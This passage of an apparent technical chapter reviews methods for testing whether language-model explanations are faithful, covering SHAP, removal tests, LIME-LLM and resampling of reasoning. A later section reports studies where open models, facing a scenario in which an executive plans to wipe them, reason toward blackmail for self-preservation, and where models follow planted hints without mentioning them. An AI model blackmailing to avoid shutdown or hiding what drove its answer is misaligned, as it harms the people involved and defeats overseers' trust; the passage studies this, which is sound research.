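Delaunay also tested the attribution methods on 86 cases with planted logical rules, so the correct explanation was known. When either of two clues was enough to trigger a decision, KernelSHAP applied to the probabilities recovered the pair's interaction in 57.1% to 82.1% of cases, depending on the model. Applying it to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), raised this to between 89.3% and 100% with no extra queries. A change from 0.98 to 0.999 is small in probability, but in log-odds it is a rise from 3.9 to 6.9. So even when a model returns exact probabilities, the analyst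 still has to choose whether to explain the probability or its log-odds.

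## Unnatural text and the distribution of a large language model

The inputs the model had never seen were easy to list for the earlier two-column dataset, because real rows came in only two kinds. A large language model trains on much of the public web and a lot of other data, and providers seldom disclose the details, so an outsider can't look up whether the training data contained anything like a prompt with half its words missing.

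### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Hase and colleagues judge whether an input is out of distribution for a fine-tuned model by comparing it with the fine-tuning data, which made the answer clear for BERT's placeholder. For a large language model, the answer can depend on which stage of training the input is compared with. The web text used early in training includes many headlines, search queries and badly scanned pages, while the conversations used later are mostly well formed. A clipped prompt may resemble the web text but not the conversations.

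Similarity to the training data is also only one of the analyst's concerns. An altered prompt may be unlike anything people send in real use, or it may change the task, so that a good response would be of a different kind. Take this prompt:

"I bought a kettle on 3 March and it broke on 20 March. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase. Can I get a refund?"

| Change to the prompt | Unlike the training data? | Unlike real use? | Changes the task? |
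| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random words deleted: "bought kettle 3 and broke March. shop refunds 30. Can get refund?" | Perhaps not, since the web contains plenty of broken text | Mostly, although some people type like this | Yes, the model first has to guess what is missing |
| The sentence about the shop's policy removed | No | No, customers often leave this out | Yes, the model can no longer apply a stated rule |
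| "30 days" replaced with "10 days" | No | No | No, but the right answer becomes "no" |

The second row is the easiest to overlook because the shortened prompt is fluent and realistic, so no check for strange text would reject it. For example, measuring the probability an open model assigns to each altered prompt would probably flag the first row, but it would miss the second.

A familiar replacement can also add its own meaning. Some tests replace words with "[REDACTED]". This marker probably appears often in the training data of large language models, in court papers and released government files, where it means that someone has hidden something sensitive. The model may respond to that meaning as well as to the missing words.

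### Refusals, requests for clarification and guesses

Without the policy sentence, the model might ask what the shop's policy is, or it might assume 30 days, because many shops allow that, and still say yes. If the altered text looks garbled or touches on medicine or law, the model might decline to answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which perturbed inputs led to refusals, and consider this a particular risk when the change makes the text less natural.

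These responses can raise or lower a score. Suppose the model answers yes all 20 times when given the full prompt. In 20 answers without the policy sentence, it says yes 8 times, asks about the policy 9 times and declines to answer 3 times. The share of yes answers falls from 1 to 0.4, so the sentence scores 0.6. A reader could conclude that the sentence turns a "no" into a "yes", although none of the 20 answers without it was "no". If the model had assumed 30 days every time, it would have answered yes every time, and the same sentence would have scored zero.

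Using only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" hides the problem, because a request for clarification counts as neither. It is safer to sort the answers into yes, no, questions and refusals, and report how the share of each changes.

Random masking makes these cases common. The kettle prompt has three sentences, so it has eight possible masks, four of which remove the question. The model's responses to those four contain little about refunds. ContextCite avoids this by never masking the question, and an analyst can do the same with any method.

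### The argument against removal tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues published their opinion paper in July 2026. Its subject is self-explanations, the reasons a language model gives in words for its own outputs. Researchers usually check these with the same removal tests as attributions, taking out the words that the explanation names. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such tests rest on three assumptions, first identified by Jacovi and Goldberg, that fail for large language models:

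- The same model should give the same output for the same input. Language models often don't, so a changed answer may be chance.
- Similar inputs should lead to similar decisions. But a language model's answer can change when a comma disappears, so a change may come from the disturbance and not from the lost content.
- Some parts of the input should matter more than others, and each should contribute independently. But a model may ignore the input and answer from stored knowledge. It may, for example, still assign a sentiment after every sentiment word has gone.

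They add that synthetic replacements may contain patterns a model can exploit. For example, some language models are known to favor text they generated themselves. The paper contains no experiments of its own.

Better controls would address the first two objections. Repeated sampling, as in DBSA, accounts for chance, and a control like the random one used for comprehensiveness accounts for the disturbance. If removing the policy sentence changes 12 of 20 answers, and removing an irrelevant sentence of the same length changes 2, the disturbance explains only a small part of the effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend measuring prompt sensitivity separately. These controls require more queries, but removal tests can still be used.

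The third objection is harder to answer because repeating the same test doesn't help. If the answer stays the same after a deletion, the deleted words may have been redundant, the model may have learned the answer in training, or the attribution may have overstated the words' importance. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation. Further queries can often narrow down the cause.

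| Possible reason for the unchanged answer | Follow-up query | Result if this is the reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another sentence in the prompt also states the 30-day policy | Remove both sentences | The answer changes |
| The model assumes 30 days anyway | Replace "30 days" with "10 days" | The answer becomes "no" |
| The model ignores the policy sentence | Replace "30 days" with "10 days" | The answer stays "yes" |

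The replacement shows that the model uses the sentence when it contradicts information stored in the model's weights. It doesn't show which source the model used when the two agreed. As in the "1 OR 1" example, either source would have been enough, but here an outsider can't remove the one stored in the weights.

A model's answer can also stay the same because the model can't do the task. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) masked the words that various explanations of Llama, Mistral and GPT models identified as important, and counted how often the predicted label changed. Without fine-tuning, the open models had near-random accuracy on two of the three datasets. If a model gives nearly every input the same label, removing words seldom changes it, even when the explanation is good. They suggest that this accounts for some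 of the inconclusive results in earlier studies. Before running a removal test, an analyst should check that the model's answers vary with the input.

### How much masking changes behaviour

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three closed models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and its reasoning. The researchers then redacted the stated reasoning steps from the question one at a time, and asked the model again after each redaction.

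About 10% of the redactions changed a model's answer. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT-5, from 86% to 85% for Claude and from 89% to 84% for Gemini. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the stated steps often don't affect the answers. That may be right, but the models could also have kept their answers because the questions contain overlapping clues and the models have a lot of medical knowledge. MedQA has been public since 2021, so they may have seen some of the questions in training. Some of the changed answers could also be due to chance, because the models ran at their default settings and none of the study's six measures counts how often an answer changes when nothing is redacted.

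Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them. But these two rates have very different bases, because ChatGPT-5 initially got only eight questions wrong. The published figures imply that removing steps made about 5% of right answers wrong and about 33% of wrong answers right. Per 100 questions, the model lost between four and five right answers and gained fewer than three, so its accuracy fell.

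Adding text had a far larger effect. When the researchers appended a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. A model that barely reacts to missing text can therefore still depend heavily on what the prompt contains.

Shapley values raise the same concern, because they average over many incomplete prompts. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tested SHAP on Gemma-2-2B using pairs of statements that differed in a few words, one logical and one not. For the logical versions, SHAP gave the differing words a higher average score than the rest in only 12% of cases. Activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of the model into another, did so in nearly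 95%. Yeo and colleagues attribute SHAP's low rate to the unfamiliar word combinations it creates.

The comparison favours activation patching, however, because that method measures what accounts for the difference between two runs, and the inputs differed only in these words. SHAP compares each word with its absence, so words common to both versions can matter too. A second result in the paper is better evidence about unnatural input. When Yeo and colleagues added random noise to the model's representation of the words, the model mainly became unsure, giving both answers similar probabilities. When they substituted the words from the other statement, the model switched to the other answer, which showed what the words did.

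### Filling the gaps with a second model

LIME-LLM, which Mihaila and colleagues released in January 2026, keeps LIME's regression but replaces deletion with fluent text from a language model. To explain how a BERT classifier labelled a sentence, the method works as follows:

1. Choose 20 masks.
2. Have Claude Sonnet 4.5 write exactly one text for each mask, keeping the unmasked words verbatim and replacing the others.
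3. For half the masks, ask for a neutral infill, which should keep the predicted label. For the other half, ask for a boundary infill, which should change it.
4. Query the classifier with the 20 texts and fit a weighted sum, giving more weight to texts that resemble the original in wording and meaning.

In "The plot was terrible", a neutral infill might replace "terrible" with "dreadful", and a boundary infill might replace it with "wonderful". Masks for boundary infills more often cover words with a high prior attribution, such as strong sentiment words. The instructions for boundary infills also forbid synonyms, because the generator otherwise tends to write a word like "poor", which doesn't change the label.

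The rule of one text per mask is a response to LLiMe, a 2025 method that lets a language model paraphrase the sentence freely. A free paraphrase may change the vocabulary, grammar and tone together, and a regression then can't isolate which change affected the classifier.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the methods on 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (sentiment), HateXplain (toxic language), and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable). People had marked the words that justified each label. The main score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so ranking the words at random would average 0.5.

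| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| SHAP, removing words in nested groups | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues describe these results as gains in fidelity, but agreement with human markings measures plausibility. They also tested only texts that BERT had classified correctly, which leaves out the cases where its reasons were most likely to differ from people's.

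LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA hardly varied over 30 random seeds, so it wasn't bad luck. Reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both better than LIME-LLM. LIME may have scored badly because its runs explained the wrong class. All the CoLA test sentences were unacceptable, and the HateXplain posts were all hateful or offensive, while SST-2 was balanced between positive and negative. If LIME had always explained the classes "acceptable", "normal" and "positive", its rankings would have been reversed on the first two datasets and right about half the time on the third, which fits the scores.

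Deletion could also explain part of the CoLA result. In "The boys goes home", people would mark "goes", but deleting it leaves "The boys home", which is no more acceptable. Whatever the cause, the reported 135% improvement over LIME on CoLA is an unreliable measure of how much fluent text helps.

LLiMe's scores are below 0.5 on all three datasets, and its HateXplain score is based on only about seven posts because the method failed to produce a valid explanation for the other 86%. Mihaila and colleagues think safety filters probably blocked the toxic paraphrases. So refusals can distort an attribution even when the model being explained is a classifier that can't refuse.

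Integrated Gradients is a more informative comparison. LIME-LLM beat it by 0.016, 0.048 and 0.058, without access to BERT's internals. These leads are small for samples of 50 texts each, and the paper gives no margin of error for LIME-LLM. On a second score, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, Integrated Gradients did better on SST-2 and slightly better on HateXplain.

The generator also affects the result. Replacing Claude with GPT-4.1 lowered the score from 0.681 to 0.578 on SST-2 and from 0.627 to 0.550 on HateXplain, with the same classifier and texts. A word that none of the 20 masks covers can't get a meaningful score, so a tendency to mask words that already seem important partly decides the explanation in advance. Mihaila and colleagues also refined their instructions on development examples, and for two of the datasets Claude had supplied the important words. The classifier's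 outputs still provide a check, since "terrible" gets no credit if replacing it doesn't change them. But if BERT had learned to treat "Tuesday" as negative, LIME-LLM would find this only if some masks happened to cover "Tuesday".

The coefficients combine the two kinds of infill, which also bias the scores in opposite directions. If the generator has to preserve the label, its replacements barely change the output, so even an important word can look unimportant. If it has to change the label, the score reflects the effect of substituting an opposite word, which may be much larger than the effect of leaving the word out.

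Generating all 20 texts in one call keeps the method fairly fast. Explaining the 150 texts took 150 calls and just under an hour, compared with 3,550 calls and 11 hours for LLiMe.

### Resampling the model's own reasoning

The replacement text can also come from the model being explained. Reasoning models produce a long series of steps before answering, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, score a sentence of this reasoning as follows:

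1. Cut off the reasoning just before the sentence.
2. Let the model continue from there 100 times and record the final answers.
3. Keep only the continuations whose first sentence differs clearly in meaning from the original, as judged by an embedding model.
4. Compare their final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence.

If p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a with a different sentence, and q(a) is the share with the original one, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

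importance = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

Suppose 80% of continuations reach the right answer with the original sentence and 40% do without it, and all the others reach the same wrong answer. The importance is then 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.38. It would be zero if the sentence made no difference.

The main experiments used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and ten maths problems that it solves 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, the researchers analysed one right and one wrong solution, with an average length of 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had the highest importance. An older method, which interrupts the reasoning and forces an immediate answer, ranked calculations first.

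One problem, finding the number of binary digits in the base-16 number 66666, shows why the two methods differ. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, overlooking a leading zero. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing an answer there did not show the rise, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

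Resampling stays close to the model's own distribution because the model generates every replacement from the preceding text at its usual settings. The reasoning contains no gaps or markers, and the prompt doesn't change. Like conditional replacement, though, resampling gives a noisy comparison if the model almost always makes the same point at a given place, because few of the 100 continuations will differ in meaning.

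A model may also repeat a removed sentence's idea later on. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning, and called the number of attempts this took the sentence's resilience. They applied this to a scenario in which an AI system handling a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. They took 20 reasoning traces ending in blackmail from each of four open models.

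Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were more important. Macar and colleagues treat the self-preservation result as a null finding and don't claim that it settles what motivates the models. Values this small would also be hard to distinguish from zero, because with two possible outcomes and 100 continuations of each kind, sampling noise alone typically gives an estimate of around 0.01.

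In the same study, Macar and colleagues measured how much unnatural edits matter by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt. Some were "off-policy", meaning that the model would be unlikely to produce them at that point. These were handwritten or came from other models or from the same model in another context. The researchers got the "on-policy" sentences by resampling at that exact point. The table shows how the text immediately after the insertion changed.

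| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect / change of plan | Whistleblowing: no effect / change of plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% |
| From another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% |
| From the same model, other context | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% |

The model ignored resampled sentences about half as often as handwritten ones, although for blackmail the share of changed plans was nearly the same. Final outcomes differed more, as off-policy sentences had almost no effect while some resampled ones eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. This is good evidence that text a model wouldn't produce itself can make reasoning look less influential than it is. But a resampled sentence may express doubt and also mention details of the situation, so its larger effect may not come from naturalness alone.

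Resampling scores a model's reasoning, but Macar and colleagues also used it to trace the effect of a prompt. They gave another reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For 40 questions, they chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied growing portions of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more. The hint had influenced many small steps of the reasoning, and its effect persisted after the hint was removed. Keeping the old reasoning when part of a prompt is removed would therefore hide much of the removal's effect, so the model should reason again from the beginning.

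Resampling needs only text outputs, but the analyst must be able to read the model's reasoning and supply the start of it. Providers of closed models often show only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders mostly have to use open models, as both studies did. Resampling also takes a lot of computation. Resampling every sentence of an average solution in the maths experiment would take about 14,400 continuations and roughly 30 million tokens.

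Macar and colleagues name the computation this requires as their main limitation, but one of their experiments suggests a design that needs less. To study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview job applicants, they generated 500 reasoning traces for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the effects within each group. Sentences that called an applicant overqualified, for example, made an interview less likely. This method can show which kinds of statement affect a model's decisions in general, but not which sentence decided the outcome for one applicant.
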